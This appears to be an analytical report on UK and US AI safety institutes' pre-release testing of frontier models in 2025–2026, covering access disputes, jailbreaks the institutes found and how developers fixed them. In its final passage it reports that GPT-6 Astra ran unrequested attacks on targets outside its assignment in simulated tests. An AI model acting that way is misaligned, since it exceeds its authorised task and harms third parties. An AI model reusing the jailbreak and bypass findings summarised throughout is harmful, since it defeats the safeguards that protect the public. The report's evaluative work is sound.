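The US government had already shown that it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. At the July hearing the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed British access to advanced models "in recent weeks". By 25 July the British institute was testing Mythos 5 with Anthropic's filters against hacking switched off, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory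 AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the British institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed this in a letter to Byrne, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. That can't be right if Politico's 2024 report on Claude 3 was accurate, though it may be the first time since access became regular.

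De Zoete played down the loss. His staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and their relationships let them test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An institute with a few weeks per test can reasonably skip minor updates, but this model belonged to the Mythos family, whose hacking abilities had alarmed Washington, and the institute did not choose to skip it.

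Later that month Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official, also unnamed, told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". According to ITPro, the models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

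A British official, again unnamed, confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The British government said publicly only that the institute continued to work closely with the American government and both companies.

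There is therefore good evidence from both governments that the request was made, but none of it is attributed to a named person. The reasons for the request are less certain. The American official's explanation is hard to reconcile with the British having tested GPT-6 Astra before release, unless American agencies had finished with Astra first. The request may have been based on the order's provision for federal access before "other trusted partners", but no named official has said so.

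It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request. Mint wrote that the company appeared to have followed it, but none of the reports gives the date of the request. According to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, Anthropic said access had started with American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This suggests Washington had some say over who got the model, but it doesn't show who set the original limit.

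On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions. The next day Narayan said the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express.

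Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon. It belongs to Google, which the September reports had not listed among the companies asked to withhold models. He did not say whether the institute now had access to Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

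Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days before access returned. Seventeen days before the Telegraph's report was 24 September, about when the press first reported the request, so the institute may have been without access for longer. It had already been unable to access Mythos 5.1 since 1 September. If Politico was right about the three models launched on 22 September, the institute also missed its chance to test them before release.

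### Goodwill or a legal duty

Critics say that developers can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. Narayan replied at the July hearing that the voluntary system works. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to unreleased proprietary models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had recently evaluated all three companies' core frontier models. He credited the institute's expertise rather than law, and said that, to his knowledge, no other country, at least outside the United States, had obtained such access by statute.

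The record partly supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently gave the British institute no pre-release access in early 2024, then gave it regularly without any new law. They had reasons to cooperate, since government testers are skilled and cost the company little. Companies also risk little by giving access to an institute that cannot block a launch and publishes only selected results. Their continued cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would give access when a test threatened something they cared about, such as a launch date.

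The companies' goodwill also explains little about the September dispute, since the reported pressure came from the White House and the companies may have been willing to share their models. Narayan had described British access in July as a "very tenuous ability", and events that autumn showed that it depended on Washington as well as on the developers.

A legal duty to submit models could help by covering companies that never volunteer, setting a minimum number of days for testing and requiring a version without safeguards. Parliament could also define release so that a public preview counts. It would have to decide what developers must submit. eWeek pointed out that a test of the model alone may miss what an AI agent does once it has tools, passwords and a network connection.

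But a British law would have limited reach. Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. This is broadly true of two of them, but it fits Google DeepMind poorly because its headquarters are in London. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling in Britain, though a company could respond by launching there later. If the US government told a company not to share its model, the company would have to break British law, defy its own government or stay out of the British market. Maynard asked whether Britain could stop such models being released. Narayan conceded that it could not, and said the same of capable Chinese models, which their developers increasingly publish openly.

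British governments have wavered on legislating for AI safety. The government's reply to the MPs' 2024 report welcomed their findings on the need to legislate, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Governance of AI*. Ministers were still promising legislation that November. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister answered in writing that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). When a peer asked that October about binding regulatory functions, the reply stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

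By July 2026 Narayan was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing, but he wanted evidence that it would work better than the existing arrangement. He hadn't announced a bill when the White House made its request two months later. In October, after access returned, Butcher reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. An agreement that included the United States could do what a British statute can't, which is to make Washington accept that allied governments may test American models. In September, however, Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

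## Whether developers fixed the weaknesses the institutes found

Early access is useful only if the developer acts on what the testers find, and most of the public evidence about that comes from the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025, describe the companies' work with the institutes and give examples of weaknesses and repairs. The AI Security Institute welcomed both posts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Later that month NIST, CAISI's parent agency, claimed "concrete security improvements" at both companies in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. Of these four statements, only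 the two by the companies whose products had the weaknesses describe what happened.

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks for its user by browsing the web and running code, and it can read accounts such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025). Anyone who takes control of such an agent can act in the user's name.

CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its team learn how the system worked, and attacked it after release. The team found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that person had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but its staff then found a way past those protections, and their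 demonstration attack worked about half the time. They reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed it within one business day.

This case clearly reaches the third step of the five-step scale, the developer's own statement that it acted. OpenAI mentions no retest, by CAISI or anyone else. The evidence that CAISI caused the repair is stronger than usual, though. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities a day after the report, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and called them novel, which implies that its own staff had not known about them. Customers were already using the product by then, so this is a success for testing after release but little evidence about testing before it.

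The British institute worked on the same product for longer. In May 2025 its staff began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, both in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. OpenAI's own frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for extra safeguards on systems it treats as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company put both ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 in that category, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

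OpenAI gave the testers far more access than a customer would get, including prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the institute attacked them again.

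The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforces its policies or to further train its classifiers (the programs that flag harmful material). OpenAI also closed a set of gaps that let harmful material bypass its moderation entirely. It says it "triaged" the reports but not how many it acted on, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the reported problems it fixed.

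Unlike in the CAISI case, the institute retested the safeguards by continuing to attack the repaired versions. OpenAI reports that the institute considered them "substantially strengthened" over those months. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that it would probably detect a real attacker through its monitoring and eventually ban the account. That is plausible, but these sessions could not show it directly because bans were switched off for the testers.

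*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the whole method. Testers found vulnerabilities, OpenAI fixed them, and "now it's unclear how hard it is to find vulnerabilities". The post cites the company's own scores, in which training the model to refuse stopped bad outputs for 88% and 97% of prompts on two test sets, and the monitor scored 84% on another. Sophisticated users may well be better at getting past the safeguards than the prompts in a test set. The British retests partly answer this objection, since the testers kept looking for new attacks instead of repeating old ones. However, the public got only the phrase "substantially strengthened", with no figure for how many hours an attack took at the start and at the end.

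### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for harmful content. Both institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers, before and after release, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them versions of the models with protection ranging from none to full, documents on how the safeguards worked, and a list of weaknesses it already knew about. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores during testing, so they could tell how close an attack had come to being caught.

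Anthropic describes five kinds of finding. It patched a weakness that let some requests bypass an early version of the classifiers entirely. It also improved its detection and filtering in response to two groups of attacks that disguised harmful material in different ways. The testers had also built an automated system to refine their own attacks, which produced a further universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

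The remaining finding led to the most substantial change that either company has described. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's standard detection. Anthropic says the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness, rather than only fix this one. A redesign should protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and it can carry over to later models. Anthropic knows why it redesigned its own product, but it wrote this public statement afterwards to celebrate a partnership, so the statement is weaker evidence than an engineer's message from the week of the discovery would be.

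Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses the testers found, which institute found them, or which repairs it finished before a model went on sale. It continued to give the institutes its latest versions, so they probably tested the repaired classifiers, but it published no results from any such tests. It also credited the institutes with useful advice on what evidence a safety case needs, on monitoring after release and on responding quickly to new attacks, but outsiders cannot check that claim.

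Both accounts are about companies that chose to talk. The New York Times reported that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Google's Gemini, but did not report what Google did about them.

### GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British institute tested how good the model was at hacking and how well OpenAI's safeguards stopped ordinary users from getting its help with hacking. The model completed one of the institute's simulated attacks on a corporate network from start to finish in one of ten attempts, which made it urgent to know whether the safeguards worked.

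OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to develop. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model was working as an agent. OpenAI then made "several updates" to its safeguards, but the institute "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" because the version it had received contained a configuration problem. OpenAI launched the model without this verification and did not explain why it hadn't waited until the institute had a working version. It also gave no dates for the test or the updates.

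Here too, the only evidence of a fix is OpenAI's statement that it acted. The updates may have worked. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the failure in a sentence of the system card. It could have written only that the institute tested the safeguards and that OpenAI then improved them, and GPT-5.5 would have looked like another success.

Critics took this as proof that the arrangement does not work. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim wrote that Anthropic had kept its comparably capable Mythos model from the general public, whereas OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 widely and relying on its safeguards to prevent dangerous uses. The only government team to have broken those safeguards could not say whether they now held. He wrote that the public was "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework". Sunak used the same image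 when he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

Hashim's complaint is more about who decides when a model launches than about GPT-5.5. He allowed that the updated safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI's monitoring and account bans gave extra protection, but he objected that a company with no duty to listen to the testers can launch before they have finished. Outside verification, one of the institute's founding purposes, failed here because of an ordinary technical problem that no rule required anyone to fix before launch. Repeating the original attack on the right version would presumably have taken hours or days, although a proper search for new attacks would have taken longer.

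In the system card, OpenAI also relies on other evidence, including red-teaming campaigns it ran with outside experts, who used hacking requests chosen to test the limits of its policy. OpenAI says the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that those campaigns had found and confirmed. This is evidence about the version customers got, which the institute could not supply. However, OpenAI reported the result itself, and the result concerns jailbreaks the company already knew about. OpenAI's statement also refers to jailbreaks "from these campaigns" and does not mention the jailbreak the British institute found.

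OpenAI argues more broadly that no single layer of its safeguards has to be perfect. It trains the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier then picks out conversations about hacking and passes them to a second model, which blocks dangerous answers. If an account keeps triggering the monitors, OpenAI can restrict or ban it, sometimes after a person has reviewed the account. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive abilities for security professionals whose identity it has checked, under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

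Six hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but it is less than a day's work for a criminal group, and once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. But OpenAI can more easily notice and block a method that many people use, and it may ban an attacker's account before the six hours are up. The institute's six-hour figure doesn't account for the risk of a ban, and OpenAI published no figures on how quickly its bans take effect.

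The institute may have checked the final version later without saying so. As of late October 2026, its public list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, included an evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities but no title mentioning a retest of the model's safeguards.

OpenAI released its next model family, GPT-5.6, in July 2026 with stricter protections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards on Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than earlier ones did, though they also hinder legitimate users somewhat. They include new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The company also says it reproduces, mitigates and retests each reported jailbreak.

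The British testers still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.5's launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the system card on the blog of Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected that further testing would uncover similar ones. This suggests that the repairs, even if they stopped the reported attacks, did not solve the underlying weakness for the next model.

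### Findings and fixes compared

| Case | Finding | Fix | Retest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, account security (CAISI, 2025) | Two vulnerabilities that could let an attacker act as the user | Within one business day | None reported | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological misuse (UK institute, May to August 2025) | More than a dozen reports, including universal jailbreaks | Changes to the product, enforcement and classifiers; number not published | Repeated rounds by the institute, which judged the safeguards "substantially strengthened" | OpenAI |
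| Constitutional Classifiers (both institutes, 2025) | A range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks; number not published | Patches and a redesign; work on one jailbreak continued | Institutes had access to later versions; results not published | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, hacking (UK institute, 2026) | One universal jailbreak, after six hours | Several updates | The institute could not verify the final version | OpenAI |
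| GPT-5.6, hacking (UK institute, 2026) | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch | Mitigations for the specific attacks | OpenAI says it retests; the institute expected similar attacks to turn up | OpenAI, Penligent |

An institute's assessment of the repaired safeguards has been published only for the 2025 work on biological misuse, and that assessment comes from OpenAI's post. The table includes no case in which a third party with no stake in the partnership repeated the test. The five cases are also ones that somebody chose to publicise, so they can't be used to estimate how often developers fix what the institutes report.

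The 2025 accounts establish that the institutes find real weaknesses and that at least two developers respond with engineering work. The accounts are unlikely to be invented, because they are specific and the institutes, which know what happened, endorsed them. It is much less certain that the repairs last.

### How long it takes to break a model

If repairs accumulate, successive models should become harder to break. The British institute published data on this in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, they recorded how much expert time it took to find a universal jailbreak that made the model comply at a high rate.

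The testers broke the older system in 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The newer one took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a method. The report's figure of about 40 times more effort compares these two times. The testers expected a novice to need far longer.

The comparison covers only two systems, which the institute calls Model A and Model B without naming them or their developers. The UK government's announcement of "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations therefore goes further than the data, as does Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which described the rise as happening across "multiple model generations". B may not be the successor to A, and if the systems came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect one company being more careful than the other. Two results also cannot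 show whether there was a steady trend or just one unusually weak system followed by one unusually strong one.

Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team reported that breaking the same model's protections took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests (Davies, 2025). The protections against those other requests were therefore hardly more difficult to break than those of the weaker system in the 40-fold comparison.

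In a later test outside biology, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for hacking requests took six hours. That is much longer than Davies' ten minutes, and OpenAI had added protections against hacking in the meantime. But the two times are only loosely comparable, because the models may have come from different developers and Davies' figure covered other categories of harm, which may not have included hacking.

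The number of hours it takes to jailbreak a model is an imperfect measure of its robustness, because it also depends on the attackers' skill and tools, which improve over time. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a model that took an expert seven hours to jailbreak in 2025 might take less now, even if its safeguards have not changed. The figure also does not measure danger directly. The institute notes that a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

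The testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tried. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have provided. However, bypassing the safeguards now takes more effort on some systems and for some kinds of request. The institute argues that this still matters because it can delay dangerous abilities becoming easy to obtain and widely available, and defenders can use the time.

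None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can switch off any filters and easily remove the refusal training, and the developer cannot patch downloaded copies. According to the summary of Davies' talk, such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An institute that reports a weakness after release can at best influence the next version.

### How much credit the institutes can take

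Stronger safeguards seem to come from deliberate work, whether by the institutes or by developers' safety teams, rather than from models becoming more capable. The trends report used data from a public competition in which people attacked a range of models. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on a standard test of scientific knowledge. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), which means that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness.

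According to the AI Security Institute, the developers did most of that work. It says the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them, and Davies made the same point in his talk. This is believable because the institute had reason to claim more credit for itself. In its report, the institute attributes the progress on biological misuse to new methods of safety training, such as OpenAI's, extra monitoring, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more effort to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. The companies developed the training and monitoring methods. The institutes' red teams contributed most directly to finding jailbreaks, though their findings sometimes influenced the monitoring too, as in Anthropic's redesign.

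The institutes were not the only ones testing these models. Before the ChatGPT Agent launch, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. OpenAI says it tested its biological safeguards for more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The institutes have not published how many hours they spent on any of these models, so nobody can calculate their share of the testing.

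Hours would be a poor measure of the institutes' contribution. The British testers could read the monitor's reasoning and study the design of the safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that this access led to subtler findings. Anthropic said that bounty hunters send in many varied reports, while specialist teams can uncover complex weaknesses. The companies could have hired private specialists on similar terms instead, and in some cases they did. They could not as easily have hired people with a government's knowledge of biological weapons or intelligence work, and both companies listed that knowledge among the institutes' strengths.

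But the same access makes some of the fixes less valuable than they sound. OpenAI pointed out that malicious users, who lack inside information and can be banned, would have had much more trouble finding certain failures that the institute found. Fixing these weaknesses is still sensible, since attackers may learn more over time, but it prevents less harm in the short run than fixing ones that any determined user could find.

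The timing does not settle the matter either. OpenAI's intensive work with the British institute began in May 2025, and that collaboration could have helped strengthen Model B only if the model came out afterwards. The institute says only that it tested systems released between 2024 and 2025. It could clear this up by publishing two dates, without naming either company.

The cases so far support crediting the institutes with particular repairs. CAISI very probably caused the one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent, and a government team's jailbreak probably caused Anthropic's redesign, or at least brought it forward. The developers' own spending is more likely to be the main cause of the 40-fold gain, and the size of the institutes' contribution is unknown.

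In its latest tests before December 2025, the British institute found that some systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others withstood many hours of attempts by specialists. Such large differences between the developers it works with also suggest that its reports were not enough to produce strong safeguards. The developers with weak safeguards may have ignored its findings or received them too late to act. The institute did not name them, so customers and ministers could not ask them which had happened.

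## Whether the institutes delayed or reshaped any release

A delayed or restricted launch would be better evidence of an institute's influence than a repaired filter, because the repair costs little, while holding back a finished model loses the developer sales and perhaps its lead over rivals. In 2026 developers released several models late or to fewer customers than usual, and shelved at least one. The institutes had tested some of these models, but that alone doesn't show that they caused the decisions, because developers don't have to wait for test results. OpenAI, for example, began selling GPT-5.5 in April before the British institute could confirm that the model's safeguards worked.

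### Claude Mythos Preview

That same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the aim of the scheme of the same name was to give defenders a head start. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in critical infrastructure. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the partners' work.

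Anthropic attributed the restriction to the model's capabilities rather than to the British institute's results, writing in the system card that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. The institute did have early access to the model, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the card's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety policy. The commenter was replying to a reading in which the policy had simply failed to control the release, and argued that the company was worried about specific threats rather than about general intelligence growing too powerful. On either reading, neither a government nor the company's own rules required the restriction.

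The timing is also evidence against the institute having caused the restriction. HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype* reports that Anthropic announced the restriction first and the institute published its results the following week. The testers could have reported privately before that. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. If so, a private report from the institute could have been the reason only if Anthropic received it by February.

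The institute's test results were milder than Anthropic's own case for caution. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On individual hacking tasks, it was not significantly different from other recent models, HEAL Security reported. The institute also could not determine whether the model could seriously damage well-defended systems, according to the technology news site DIGIT. These results are therefore unlikely to have persuaded Anthropic to be cautious.

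The institute's work did help governments and the public judge the decision. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, had dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. The institute had been running the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models and say how much more capable it was. But this is not evidence that the institute changed the release, which Anthropic appears to have decided by itself.

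### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic ended the restriction on 9 June by releasing the next version of the model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

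Testers from both governments worked on the model. The British institute had access before the release, though it may have produced only interim results. According to Transformer, the system card lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model "days before" Anthropic took it offline. It was on sale for only three days, so that could mean just before or just after the launch. As far as anyone outside knows, Anthropic launched on schedule. In the system card, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as low, but noted that general availability opened new ways for harm to arise.

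The finding that took the model off the market came from a company, Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the model's safeguards, and it identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States immediately. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

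Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials may have made this request before taking other action.

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the problem for the next two weeks. It trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report, and says the classifier now stops the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

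On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

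### How serious the flaw was

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them against the United States. Sobhan reported that officials were worried about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia, and that on the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The officials did not publish evidence that Amazon's technique unlocked the abilities they feared.

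Anthropic's reply was much more specific. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If Anthropic tested fairly, Amazon's technique would have given an attacker nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere.

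Anthropic explained that the filter had blocked such a request because the company sets its classifiers to reject some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests within the margin gives the user help with some routine defensive work, and in Anthropic's view every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor type. The company is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, and it said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

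This is a good argument about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It is weaker on what else the technique might have produced, because Anthropic compared the models on the examples Amazon happened to collect. A better test would have had independent attackers spend a week or two trying to extend the method to the abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic also had a large financial stake in the answer, having recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

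Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was a check on a final configuration, which the British institute had been unable to make for GPT-5.5. However, the public has only Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's verdict because, according to Transformer, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments that same month.

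If CAISI's researchers thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, their verdict also gave little support to the government's order, which treated those safeguards as a danger to national security. The two positions don't necessarily contradict each other, since strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but an order based on CAISI's technical judgement would presumably have looked different.

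Anthropic pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
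- how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons hold up. Its scores on the others are harder to judge from the published account. A scale like this would have made the June argument more orderly, but it will rate the products of the companies writing it. It would be more credible if a government institute with experienced red teams wrote it.

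### CAISI's part in the order

Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI was far from the decision, even though it sits inside the Commerce Department, which signed the order. It describes the order as the result of a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including the former AI czar David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Even Lutnick, the commerce secretary, apparently had less influence than they did.

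Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was not among them. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

The decision to restore access seems to have been political too. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening the models, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for demands closer to Sacks's views. CAISI's tests may have made it easier for Lutnick to agree, but the evidence supports no stronger claim about the institute's influence. Lutnick's published conditions concern Anthropic's future behaviour, not test results.

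Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and Transformer has argued for a stronger CAISI, so it had some reason to emphasise the institute's weakness. Anthropic's own timeline matches Transformer's account on the main point. It goes from Amazon's report to the government's order, and CAISI appears only afterwards, when it tested the repair.

The case shows that a government can change a release and a safeguard. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, so without the order it would probably not have pulled the model worldwide or rushed out a filter that annoys programmers. Judged by what would have happened otherwise, this is the clearest change in conduct of the period. But the government forced it through its legal power to control exports, which neither institute has. On 30 June Anthropic also promised to give "designated government partners" earlier access to its models and safeguards, and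 to assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators. It did not promise that CAISI would be one of those partners.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

While Fable 5 was offline, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and put off the full public launch until July. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on 26 June that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI was free to refuse, because President Trump's June executive order on testing had created only a voluntary scheme, and officials were still working out its details. But the government had just switched off a competitor's product, which may have made the request hard to turn down.

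According to Transformer, CAISI had as little part in this decision as in the Fable 5 order. The two institutes share research, so the British institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 could have reached Washington and worried someone there. No official or company has said this happened, and the worry over Fable 5 is enough to explain the request. OpenAI's system card, like Anthropic's, lists British findings but no American ones.

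An institute is more likely to have influenced the release of GPT-6 Astra. The British institute tested the model before release. American agencies probably did too, given CAISI's agreement with OpenAI, but the evidence is indirect.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in its frontier safety policy, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow, and gave only a small group of testers its full hacking abilities.

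The British results would have justified this caution. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute switched off OpenAI's hacking filters and ran the pre-release model in a full simulation. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on a software supplier, against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

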